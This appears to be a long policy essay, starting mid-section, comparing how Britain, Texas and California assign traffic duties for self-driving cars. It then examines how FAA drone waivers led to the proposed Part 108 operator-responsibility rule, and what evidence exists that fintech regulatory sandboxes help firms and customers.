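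The suspension stops the car from driving itself and does not provide a new duty-holder. The user-in-charge becomes an ordinary driver again, and a vehicle with no controls has to stay off the road. Anyone who could not reasonably have known of the suspension keeps the immunity. A former self-driving entity can still be penalised for what happened while it held the role, although an insolvent company may pay nothing. The result is harsh for people who bought such a car, and the procedure gives them no compensation.

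Injury claims are handled separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to show that a machine was negligent, the difficulty an industry group raised about Australia's insurance schemes.

Almost none of the 2024 Act took effect when it became law. The UK Parliament left ministers to bring it into force in stages, and much of the detail depends on regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Act allows for such services through permits that exempt them from taxi, private-hire and bus legislation. The Law Commissions had recommended interim permits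 partly because they thought there was too little evidence to write permanent rules. So Britain is also using exemptions while it prepares to reassign the driver's duties.

### Texas: the machine drives and the company gets the ticket

American states have moved the duties through much simpler legal arrangements. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which the state has enforced since 28 May 2026, makes an engaged automated driving system the legal operator of the vehicle. But any traffic citation goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run the vehicle or, if the vehicle does not operate under one, to its owner. Texas previously treated the owner of the driving system as the operator and deemed the system to hold a licence. The new law instead requires no driving licence while the system is engaged.

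In Texas, a company needs authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails, and that they meet federal standards and are insured. It must also have given the state a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. If the paperwork is complete, the department has to approve the application, and the authorisation never expires. The company itself vouches that its vehicles can drive safely and legally, whereas in Britain the Secretary of State must form an opinion on this.

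The department can step in later if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and has caused serious injury or is likely to. It must first give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem and certify that it has done so. If the company fails to, the department decides on a suspension or restriction, which takes effect only after a short review period. If the company asks for a hearing and the state does not hold it within 60 days, the suspension lapses. Oddly, Texas lets the department suspend a company immediately for failing to keep its documents up to date, which is faster than it can act on dangerous driving.

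Texas also allows exemptions. Its Public Safety Commission can exempt automated vehicles from a specific traffic or vehicle law if it finds that this will not put the public at risk. The statute goes further for automated commercial vehicles, such as lorries, and exempts them from any provision that "by its nature reasonably applies only to a human driver". Limits on a driver's working hours clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the duty to put out warning triangles does, since other drivers need to know about a stopped lorry whether or not a human was driving it. This blanket exception saves the legislature from examining each rule, but leaves regulators, companies and courts to argue over the doubtful ones.

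### California: a notice without a fine

Until this year, California police could stop a driverless car but had no way to cite it for a moving violation. In September 2025, for example, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by the Miami Herald, said the state had written its new rule "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled".

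The rule implements a statute called AB 1777. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the vehicle with the registration and insurance documents or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer saw driving that appeared dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

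The notice carries no fine, but a parking ticket does. San Francisco has issued Waymo more than 8,300 parking tickets since January 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). A parking violation can therefore cost the company more than a red-light violation that an officer catches.

A manufacturer can lose its permit, or have it restricted, merely for sending a notice late. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates, when public safety requires it. The permit is harder to get than a Texas authorisation. A maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must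 submit a safety case.

How well this works depends on whether the DMV acts on what it receives. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It now has narrower options than suspending a whole company, which may make it more willing to act. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, does not link the ban to any noncompliance notice.

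The DMV does not appear to have published a count of the notices police have issued since July. In February it proposed adding them to the data that companies regularly report, so totals may become available. The closest comparable figure from Texas is the 83 tickets for Waymo in Austin reported in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). As the title suggests, most of those tickets have little to do with how the cars behave in moving traffic.

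### A driverless car passes a school bus

American states require traffic to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped buses in several states, according to The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported 19 cases, some of which happened after Waymo changed its software to prevent further violations. The company recalled its software over the problem that December.

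Suppose a driverless taxi with nobody in the front does the same today, and no one is hurt. In Britain, passing the bus would not automatically be an infraction, because British law has no general rule that traffic must stop for a school bus. Under the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, drivers should pass slowly and carefully. Reassignment transfers only the duties that drivers already have, so the comparison has to assume that the taxi passes so fast, with children about to cross, that a human driver would be guilty of careless driving. The British column also assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force.

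| | Britain | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | The self-driving entity, once the Secretary of State has learned of the incident and intends to act | The authorisation holder, through a police citation | The manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |
| Who takes the penalty | The self-driving entity, if the Secretary of State chooses to impose one | The authorisation holder, which receives the citation | No one pays a fine, but the manufacturer's permit is at risk |
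| What the company must fix | Whatever a compliance notice specifies | Nothing, unless the state finds the vehicle unsafe and likely to cause serious injury | Nothing automatically, though the DMV can restrict the fleet |

The passenger is not responsible for the driving in any of the three. In Texas the fine for a first offence is between $500 and $1,250, and the company can pay it without changing the software. To demand a correction, the state would have to show that the vehicle was unsafe and that serious injury was likely. One pass at low speed with no child in sight might not be enough, but 19 cases in a single city would be much stronger evidence. If the state issued a notice, the company would have to explain what it had changed in the driving system or its operations.

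A California officer who thought children were in danger could mark the notice for priority review, and the manufacturer would have to send it to the DMV within a day of receiving it. The DMV could then keep the manufacturer's cars out of certain places until it was satisfied. Because the DMV relies on the manufacturer to deliver evidence against itself, late delivery is a ground for action against the permit.

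Britain's regulator could order the most specific fix, but it might be the slowest to learn of the problem, because police officers don't ticket the self-driving entity at the roadside. The Act requires the Secretary of State to have arrangements for identifying such incidents, and allows regulations that would make police forces and local councils report them. Without those reports, the regulator could easily never learn of a near miss outside a school.

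## Why is American drone law moving from waivers to operator responsibility?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, has let businesses fly drones by exemption since 2014. It now proposes a general rule for long-distance flights because approving them one applicant at a time has become unmanageable. The rule would make the operating company responsible for these flights, because the FAA expects software to do most of the flying and leave individual pilots little to be responsible for.

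The general federal flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot the final say over its operation. The pilot must hold a certificate, prepare for the flight, and watch for and avoid other aircraft. This last duty, known as "see and avoid", assumes that someone in the cockpit can see outside.

A person flying a drone from the ground can do something similar while the drone is in view. Once it is five miles away behind a ridge, they depend on a radio link, sensors, and other aircraft broadcasting their positions. The industry calls this flying "beyond visual line of sight". Most of the commercial value lies in these flights, because a delivery drone that must stay within sight of its pilot saves very little over a van.

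### From film sets to a general rule

In Section 333 of a 2012 aviation act, Congress let the FAA allow some drones to fly without an airworthiness certificate, the official finding that an aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA granted the first Section 333 exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television production companies. It also waived rules that made little sense for a small drone, such as the requirement to carry the aircraft's papers on board. But while the exemptions relaxed rules about the aircraft, they didn't relax the pilot's duties. A certificated pilot still had to fly the drone, keep it in sight and stay within the closed set.

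By August 2016 the FAA had issued more than 5,500 of these exemptions, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2016). The FAA did this partly by quickly approving applications that resembled earlier ones. MediaPost's *U.S. Agency To Audit Drone Flying Approvals* reports that the auditors found the FAA had become more efficient at granting exemptions but had no way to verify that companies kept to the conditions. If nobody checks the conditions, an exemption is closer to deregulation than to a supervised trial.

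In June 2016 the FAA issued a general rule for small drones, Part 107. It let people fly drones under 55 pounds commercially without an exemption or an airworthiness certificate. They needed a remote pilot certificate, which requires a written test but no experience of flying a crewed aircraft. They had to fly one drone at a time, by day, below 400 feet in most places, within sight and away from bystanders. The remote pilot was responsible for the flight.

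The exemptions probably did not produce Part 107. The FAA (2015) proposed the rule in February 2015, only five months after the first exemptions, when it had little experience to draw on. The exemptions may have influenced the final version, but they served mainly as a stopgap while the agency finished a rule it had already designed.

### Waivers from the new rule

Part 107 lets the FAA waive several of its limits, including those on night flying and flying out of sight, if an applicant shows that the flight will be safe. AIN's *DOT IG Auditing FAA Drone Operation Waivers* (2017) reported that by April 2017 the agency had received more than 1,000 applications and granted over 300.

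The FAA aimed to decide waiver requests within 90 days. A 2018 audit found that it was struggling to get enough information from applicants, keep up with the number of requests and respond on time, according to Unmanned Aerial Online's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions*. Applicants were partly to blame. In its *Waiver Trend Analysis*, the FAA said that many applications were two sentences or less, which is too short to make much of a safety case. But in 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had no guidance clearly explaining how it reviewed requests or which of its offices took part.

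Night flying is the best example of waivers turning into a general rule. Drone U, a training company, cites an FAA count of 1,233 night waivers by the end of 2017. The usual conditions included a light visible from three miles away and a pilot who had learned about the hazards of flying in the dark. In 2021 the FAA changed Part 107 to let any remote pilot fly at night under much the same two conditions. Granting the waivers had given the agency a good idea of what the rule should contain.

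Flight beyond the pilot's sight is harder to standardise. A lamp that works in one state will work in another, but a drone's ability to avoid other aircraft depends on the terrain, the local traffic and the detection equipment. Pilot Institute, another training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator that must manage 20 waivers to keep its inspections running.

The FAA does not waive the line-of-sight rule for anyone carrying other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies instead had to obtain an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and small commuter airlines, along with exemptions from provisions that assume a crew on board. Wing, owned by Google's parent company, received the first such certificate for drones in 2019. By the end of 2025 the FAA had certified seven drone operators this way, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).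 In 2023 the agency also issued exemptions that let a few companies, including a UPS subsidiary, fly drones out of sight without posting observers along the route.

An air carrier certificate gives the company its own duties, such as training staff and controlling flights, in addition to those of its pilots. So the drone delivery companies were already partway to operator responsibility.

The FAA got faster at granting waivers. A 2025 audit by the inspector general found that the waiver process had "significantly improved" and that approvals for flights beyond the operator's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The forecast for 2027 was over a million, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Officials could not consider that many individually, even with a more streamlined process.

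### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight at or below 400 feet and weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the approach as a "corporate responsibility model", in which the operating organisation, rather than an individual, is primarily responsible for safety and compliance.

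The operator would need one of two approvals. A permit covers lower-risk work within fixed limits on weight, fleet size and the number of people living below. The FAA sorts places into five categories of population density, from remote land in Category 1 to big-city centres in Category 5. These are some of the limits DLA Piper lists for permits:

| Use | Heaviest drone | Most drones active | Densest area allowed |
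|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb | 100 | Category 3 |
| Farming | 1,320 lb | 10 | Category 1 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb | 25 | Category 3 |
| Recreation | 55 lb | 1 | Category 3 |

A delivery company that wants to fly 101 drones, or to serve a city centre, would need an operating certificate instead. The FAA would examine its plans more thoroughly and supervise it more closely. The company would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a documented process for finding and dealing with hazards.

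A permit would last 24 months, and Pilot Institute says that companies would have to apply at least 120 days in advance, which is longer than the 90 days in which the FAA aimed to decide on a waiver. Permits would save companies effort because one permit could replace several waivers, and companies could read the limits before applying. The FAA would still have to approve the area where each operator flies.

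Companies would have to appoint an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. The supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training and compliance with the rules. The coordinator would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot certificate.

A flight coordinator would instead need five hours of supervised experience with the specific drone model, and another five hours every year to stay current. The proposal limits working time to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. One coordinator could watch several drones through a simplified interface that allows little manual control. The manufacturer would state in its manual how many drones one person may oversee, and the FAA would assess each plan to fly several at once separately.

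The licensing rule thus disappears, and the company becomes responsible for its people's competence. Testing flying skills would make little sense for a job that involves almost no flying, and the FAA argues in the proposal that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, 2025).

The change also affects penalties. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot who breaks the rules, but it could not do that to a supervisor or coordinator who has none. It could instead threaten the company's permit or operating certificate, which matters much more to a delivery business than one employee's certificate.

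The proposal still makes one person, the operations supervisor, "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, which is almost exactly how the flight rules describe a pilot in command. A supervisor could therefore be blamed for software that somebody else wrote, as the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash was. Unlike that driver, though, the supervisor would have authority over training and procedures.

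Some of the pilot's old work would go to other companies. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the FAA has accepted and declare that the drones comply. They would also have to collect flight data and keep it for two years. Firms called automated data service providers would help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft, although operators could provide this service themselves. After a collision, investigators might have to work out whether the operator, the drone or the data was at fault.

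### Who gives way?

Pilots' groups object most strongly to a change in the right of way. Small drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108 they would still give way near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere they would have to give way only to aircraft that broadcast their positions through ADS-B or a simpler electronic device. A low-flying helicopter or crop-spraying plane that wasn't broadcasting would have to give way to the drone.

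The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray crops well below 400 feet, warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association also oppose the change. As Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, they think the requirements for drones to detect other aircraft are too weak and object to the lighter training and oversight of the people in charge.

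The FAA generally holds that all aircraft should be electronically visible. In its 2026 strategy report, the agency says it is time to move on from "looking out of plexiglass windows" to avoid collisions. Drone companies and others interviewed for GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) said that ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, was more effective than detecting aircraft by sensors or radar. But some aircraft lawfully fly without it, including those on certain police flights and those whose equipment has failed.

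The pilots have the stronger argument. Part 108 would reassign part of the duty to avoid a collision to pilots who have nothing to do with the drone. A crop-spraying pilot could keep the right of way by buying a transmitter. Without one, the pilot would have to spot and avoid a small drone while flying a few feet above a field, which may be impossible. A law that reassigns a duty should give it to someone who can carry it out, and the drone company can more easily pay for sensors than the pilot can see its drone.

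The FAA seems to have accepted this point at least partly. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period specifically for right of way and electronic visibility. The FAA's official record of the proposal (2025) shows more than a million comments. DLA Piper (2025) puts the number at just over 3,000, so the larger figure may include many copies of the same letters.

### Pilots who still fly

Drone pilots had a different complaint, because Part 108 would end the beyond-sight waivers available under Part 107. Someone who inspects roofs or maps farmland alone, steering the drone by hand or along a simple programmed route, would have to become a Part 108 operator to keep flying it out of sight. DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would keep most of Part 108 but add a category for low-risk flights, with a certificated remote pilot responsible for each one.

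This seems a sensible addition. The FAA's reason for dropping the pilot certificate is that the software does the flying, which isn't true when a person flies the drone. A one-person business also gains little from a rule that moves duties from the pilot to the company, because its owner is also the pilot.

European law combines the two. The European Union's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, has applied since the end of 2020 and places duties on the "UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator", which can be a person or a company. For most flights beyond the pilot's sight, the operator must assess the risks and obtain an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The operator must also designate a remote pilot for each flight, whose duties include being fit to fly and stopping the flight if it endangers others. If the drone flies autonomously, so that no pilot can intervene,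 the operator must allocate the pilot's responsibilities under its own procedures.

Europe's experience also suggests that naming a responsible company does not by itself shorten the wait for approval. Many European operators still need an individual authorisation based on their own risk assessment. Some can instead declare that they will fly within a standard scenario, because the authorities have already set its limits. Part 108's permits also rely on limits set in advance.

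### What the waiver years contributed

The FAA says its "crawl-walk-run approach" has produced valuable data and helped it write safety procedures. The night-flying rule supports this, as does a 2023 request for comment, *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*, in which the agency asked for technical advice on approaches it might use in future exemptions. The FAA was then reviewing an advisory committee's recommendations for a general rule, so it could try some of the ideas on a few companies first.

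But for years the FAA was poorly equipped to learn from the flights it approved. In 2017 the inspector general's office wrote that the agency "lacks a robust data reporting and tracking system" for drones, as quoted in TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*. Eight years later, the office was still telling the FAA to improve the data and goals of BEYOND, its main trial programme for flights beyond the operator's sight. Part 108 would require operators to report flight hours, malfunctions, loss of control and any damage over $500. The FAA would have had much better evidence for its rule if it had collected all this consistently since the first exemptions.

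The evidence is thinnest on the most disputed question. GAO found that the waivers the FAA approved had relied mostly on ADS-B to avoid other aircraft. That experience provides considerable evidence about how drones avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but much less about encounters with aircraft that don't. It also couldn't show whether crewed aircraft can safely give way to drones, because existing rules require drones to give way.

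The proposal also departs from what the FAA had already approved. In *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, Zoldi describes an industry summit where most operators said the new rules would force them to stop some of their approved flights. They had an interest in saying so, and a general rule has to keep flights safe even when the operators are less capable than the companies that win waivers. Still, if those flights had proved safe under the waivers, the FAA would need a good reason to forbid them.

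The advisory committee reported in March 2022. In testimony to Congress 39 months later, Robbins, of the drone industry's trade association, complained that there was still no draft rule. The FAA missed Congress's September 2024 deadline for the proposal by almost 11 months. In June 2025, while the proposal was still overdue, President Trump ordered the agency to publish the final rule by 1 February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, 2025), but it missed that deadline too.

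Canada moved faster than the United States. Furchtgott-Roth, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out in a comment to the FAA that Canadian rules allowing flights beyond the pilot's sight, with new certificates for pilots and operators, would take effect in November 2025. The American industry says the wait has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though such estimates depend on how quickly customers would have adopted drone delivery. Waivers reduced those losses by letting some companies fly during the delay. They may also have made the delay easier to tolerate, because companies with teams of lawyers could get permission while small competitors waited for the rule.

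The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the latest legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA did not publish the text when it submitted the rule, so the pilots did not know whether it had changed the right of way. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, wrote that the central question for the helicopter industry was whether the rule would preserve "an equivalent level of safety" for everyone already flying at low altitude.

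Under the proposal, Part 108 approvals would replace existing waivers and exemptions as those expire, according to Autonomy Global (2025). But the FAA intends to keep granting waivers, including a new kind under Section 927 of the 2024 aviation act, according to its strategy report. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that the agency also began a second phase of BEYOND in August 2026, which will study drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

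## Do fintech sandboxes work, and is it the waiver that does the work?

Britain's financial sandbox may well help start-ups raise money, but waiving rules seems to have little to do with it. Schemes elsewhere that did waive rules have attracted few firms. There is very little evidence on how customers fared under either approach.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test products on real customers, sometimes with rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first one in June 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. Unlike the American drone waivers, which let companies do things the rules prohibited, the British sandbox mostly helps firms operate within existing rules.

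### The four tools

According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the scheme is "not regulatory exempt", and a firm needs the appropriate authorisation or registration before carrying out a regulated activity. The FCA has four main tools for making a test possible.

| Tool | What the firm gets | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Permission to do regulated business on a small scale | The conditions for authorisation, in proportion to the test |
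| Rule waiver or modification | Relief from an FCA rule that is too difficult to meet in a test | National and international law |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's interpretation of its rules for that particular test | The rules themselves |
| No-action letter | A statement that the FCA will not take disciplinary action over the test | The firm's liability to its customers |

Only the waiver and the no-action letter exempt a firm from a rule. Under restricted authorisation, the firm still needs a licence but gets a limited one. The FCA also offers "informal steers", quick opinions on how its rules might apply to an early-stage product. A firm relies on a steer at its own risk, because the FCA can change its mind.

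The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool in the first year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (FCA, 2019) reports that 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorisation or a change to an existing one. By then, 110 tests were complete or under way. The FCA had also issued 149 informal steers, though that figure includes firms outside the sandbox. The FCA does not appear to have published a count of waivers or no-action letters.

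Firms' own accounts also suggest that waivers were a minor part of the scheme. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), which drew on interviews with 21 fintech firms and questionnaires from 32, found that the existing rules seldom made a test illegal. The sandbox mainly made testing cheaper, by scaling the compliance work to a small number of customers. Some firms had expected to test without authorisation but soon learned that they could not. A third of those that answered the questionnaire wanted to use the sandbox to make sure they were complying with the law, twice as many as wanted cheaper, easier or quicker authorisation. A few had products that no clear rules covered, and would not launch them until the FCA explained what the law required.

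The FCA often kept a rule in place even when it blocked what a firm wanted to test. Several start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests, which would have required authorisation as an insurer. Many could not meet the initial requirements, so the FCA suggested that they become intermediaries and find an established insurer to carry the risk. Firms that wanted to run trading venues faced a similar problem because they needed substantial capital before they could start.

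### One firm's route through the sandbox

Laka, a bicycle insurer, charges customers at the end of each month based on the claims it has settled, instead of collecting a fixed premium in advance. To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. The FCA gives each successful applicant a case officer.

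The FCA first gave Laka an informal steer on which of its activities counted as regulated. Laka used this to apply for restricted authorisation, which comes with legally binding limits that can include the number or type of customers. Laka and the FCA also drew up a testing plan, and Laka agreed to cap its premiums so that customers would know the most they could owe, regardless of how many bicycles went missing that month. Every sandbox firm needs an exit plan that protects customers when the test ends.

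The firm submits a report on its findings at the end of a test, which in those years usually lasted up to six months. Laka later obtained full authorisation and now sells its insurance without the sandbox restrictions. The FCA mentions no waiver in its account of the case.

Bud, a start-up in the first group of firms, described the paperwork in Finextra's *Inside the FCA Sandbox*. Getting from acceptance to restricted authorisation took four months, and Bud had to pay an application fee and the costs of a legal opinion and a security test. Its case officer pointed it towards solutions but did not supply them. Bud still thought this was cheaper than the conventional route, where inexperienced firms often hire consultants.

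The FCA reports that it decided applications from sandbox insurance intermediaries in around 60% of the usual time. That figure comes from a small sample and leaves out the weeks of help the firms received before applying. Several firms interviewed for the 2022 study thought the sandbox was no faster than applying normally.

### Do participants raise more money?

The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 applicants to the first cohort of its sandbox. About two years later, 76% of the accepted firms that had tested were still active in Britain, compared with 57% of the firms it had turned down. The sandbox may not explain the difference, because the FCA had chosen firms with better-developed plans, and those firms might have survived anyway. The same problem affects any comparison between firms that got in and firms that did not.

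Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tried to avoid selection bias by comparing sandbox firms with each other. The FCA admitted firms in cohorts, so they could compare a firm that had just entered with one that the FCA selected for entry a year later. They found that entry raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. Entry also improved firms' survival rates and led to more patents.

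An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), gives more detail on the funding results. Its main sample was 56 start-ups from the first five cohorts, tracked quarterly from 2014 to mid-2019. In an average quarter, a firm had about a 6% chance of raising money, and entering the sandbox added about three percentage points. This is the 50% increase, though firms still raised nothing in most quarters.

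The 15% figure is harder to interpret. Most of the quarterly amounts were zero, which has no logarithm, so the calculation used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the result mixes changes in how often firms raise money and how much they raise. The result held up under other statistical methods, including ones designed for data with many zeros.

This design works only if the date a firm entered the sandbox is unrelated to other things that affect its funding. Cornelli and colleagues found few differences between early and late cohorts in age, location and several other characteristics. Firms about to enter had also not been raising more money than firms due to enter later. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because the FCA wants firms that are ready to test, and a firm that is ready to test is probably also ready to approach investors. Its funding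 might have jumped at about that time even without the sandbox.

They also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered, matched on traits such as age, industry and location. The estimated effect was almost the same, at 15.1%. But this comparison brings back the original selection problem, since two firms of the same age in the same city can have very different products.

If the effect is real, it seems to come from reassuring investors and advising firms. It was largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and entering the sandbox brought in more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. Neither reassurance nor advice requires the FCA to waive a rule. The increase in funding peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about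 two years.

Investors may be reading too much into the FCA's approval. The FCA considers the effect on consumers and the market when it selects firms, but does not focus on whether a business is likely to be profitable.

### A second study finds no boost

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) separates two questions that the first study's main comparison does not. In the paper's terms, these are whether sandbox firms do better than similar firms outside the sandbox ("screening") and whether they do better after entry than before ("momentum").

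They matched each sandbox company with a randomly chosen fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year. This gave them 46 pairs for comparing company size and 38 for comparing fundraising. Sandbox companies had more employees and larger liabilities than their matches, and were about 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But they did not grow or raise money significantly faster after entering the sandbox. The results were similar with up to five matches for each company, and with only sandbox companies in the sample, a design close to the first study's.

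So the sandbox may simply attract and select companies that were already good at raising money. But the samples are small. After entry, the companies' quarterly chance of raising money fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. That range includes the three-point gain in the first study but not a 50% increase, which would be nearly ten points because these companies started with a chance of almost 20%.

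Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ partly because they adjusted for company characteristics differently. They also used different samples and left out companies more than seven years old. Both studies' results are compatible with a modest boost from entering the sandbox, but only one study detects it.

### Did other start-ups benefit?

The second study found more positive results for companies that never entered the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a company joined, more fast-growing start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money.

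One possible explanation is that a firm's discussions with the regulator help the firms that follow it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of an early equity crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short tutorials and quizzes. A later platform could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. This would be evidence that guidance helps, since the later firms benefit from learning how to satisfy a rule.

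Selection could also produce this pattern, if the FCA admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway or if firms applied because they saw a boom coming. The study compared each industry with itself over time, allowed for changes affecting all industries in a given quarter, and looked at the quarters before entry as well as after. These checks make it less likely that an earlier boom caused the sandbox entries, but they cannot rule out a boom that both the firms and the FCA had foreseen.

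Another weakness is that the industry categories are too broad. Many sandbox companies fall under headings such as computer programming, which include plenty of businesses that have no dealings with the FCA. An agreement about crowdfunding probably would not encourage someone to start a video-game studio, for example. The study also tested several time lags, and only some gave significant results.

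### What happened to the customers?

Funding and survival are poor measures of harm to customers. A lender can attract investment and stay in business for years while treating borrowers badly. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

The FCA's evidence on customers consists mostly of individual cases. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app that used automatic rules to move money into savings. Its users saved around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency, and its best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. These results are useful, but they come from products that worked, and transfers that were cheap in a small test may not stay that way.

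The FCA reports more about safeguards than about outcomes. In many tests of digital currency transfers, it required firms to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. A firm that promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days, or else lend them most of the value, had to hold extra capital in case it missed its deadline. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations. In one, customers received their report immediately but had to wait for a second message confirming that the advice was suitable before acting on it.

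These precautions probably prevented some harm, but they also mean that the tests show little about what would happen without them. For example, a test of automated advice in which a human checks every recommendation does not show how the advice would perform alone. Nobody can say whether sandbox customers were safer or less safe than others, because there is no comparison of their complaints, losses and compensation with those of similar customers elsewhere. The FCA said in 2019 that it would collect more information from firms and follow them for longer.

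### Schemes that did waive rules

Australia came closer to a true exemption. In December 2016 its financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, allowed firms to test certain products for up to 12 months without a licence. A firm that met the criteria only had to notify the regulator. It could serve no more than 100 retail customers, with at most A$5 million at stake in total, and it needed arrangements for handling disputes and paying compensation. The exemption waived the licensing rule but kept many conduct rules.

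Only a handful of firms used the first version. In September 2020 the government introduced a version that covered more products, lasted 24 months, and added tests of whether the idea was new and whether the benefit to the public would outweigh the harm. The low take-up of the first version could have been due to its narrow limits. But it also fits the British evidence that start-ups value the regulator's approval, because an unlicensed firm that has only notified the regulator has little to show a bank or an investor.

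Arizona opened the first state fintech sandbox in the United States in 2018. The state's attorney general could let a company serve up to 10,000 customers for two years without the state licence it would otherwise need, for example to lend or transmit money. State law against consumer fraud still applied, as did federal law, which Arizona cannot waive. Few companies joined. A fintech company usually wants customers across the country, and permission from one state does not help it in the others.

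The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued its first no-action letter in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender whose software considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Such software might break the law against lending discrimination, even unintentionally. In the letter, the Bureau's staff said they had no present intention of acting against Upstart under that law. In return, Upstart had to report on its lending and compare its results with those of a conventional model.

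This produced customer data of the kind the British studies lack. In 2019 the Bureau published Upstart's comparison, in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. But in 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform had quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. An average across all applicants can hide such a difference, so a regulator that asks for data in exchange for a no-action letter also needs to decide which groups to compare.

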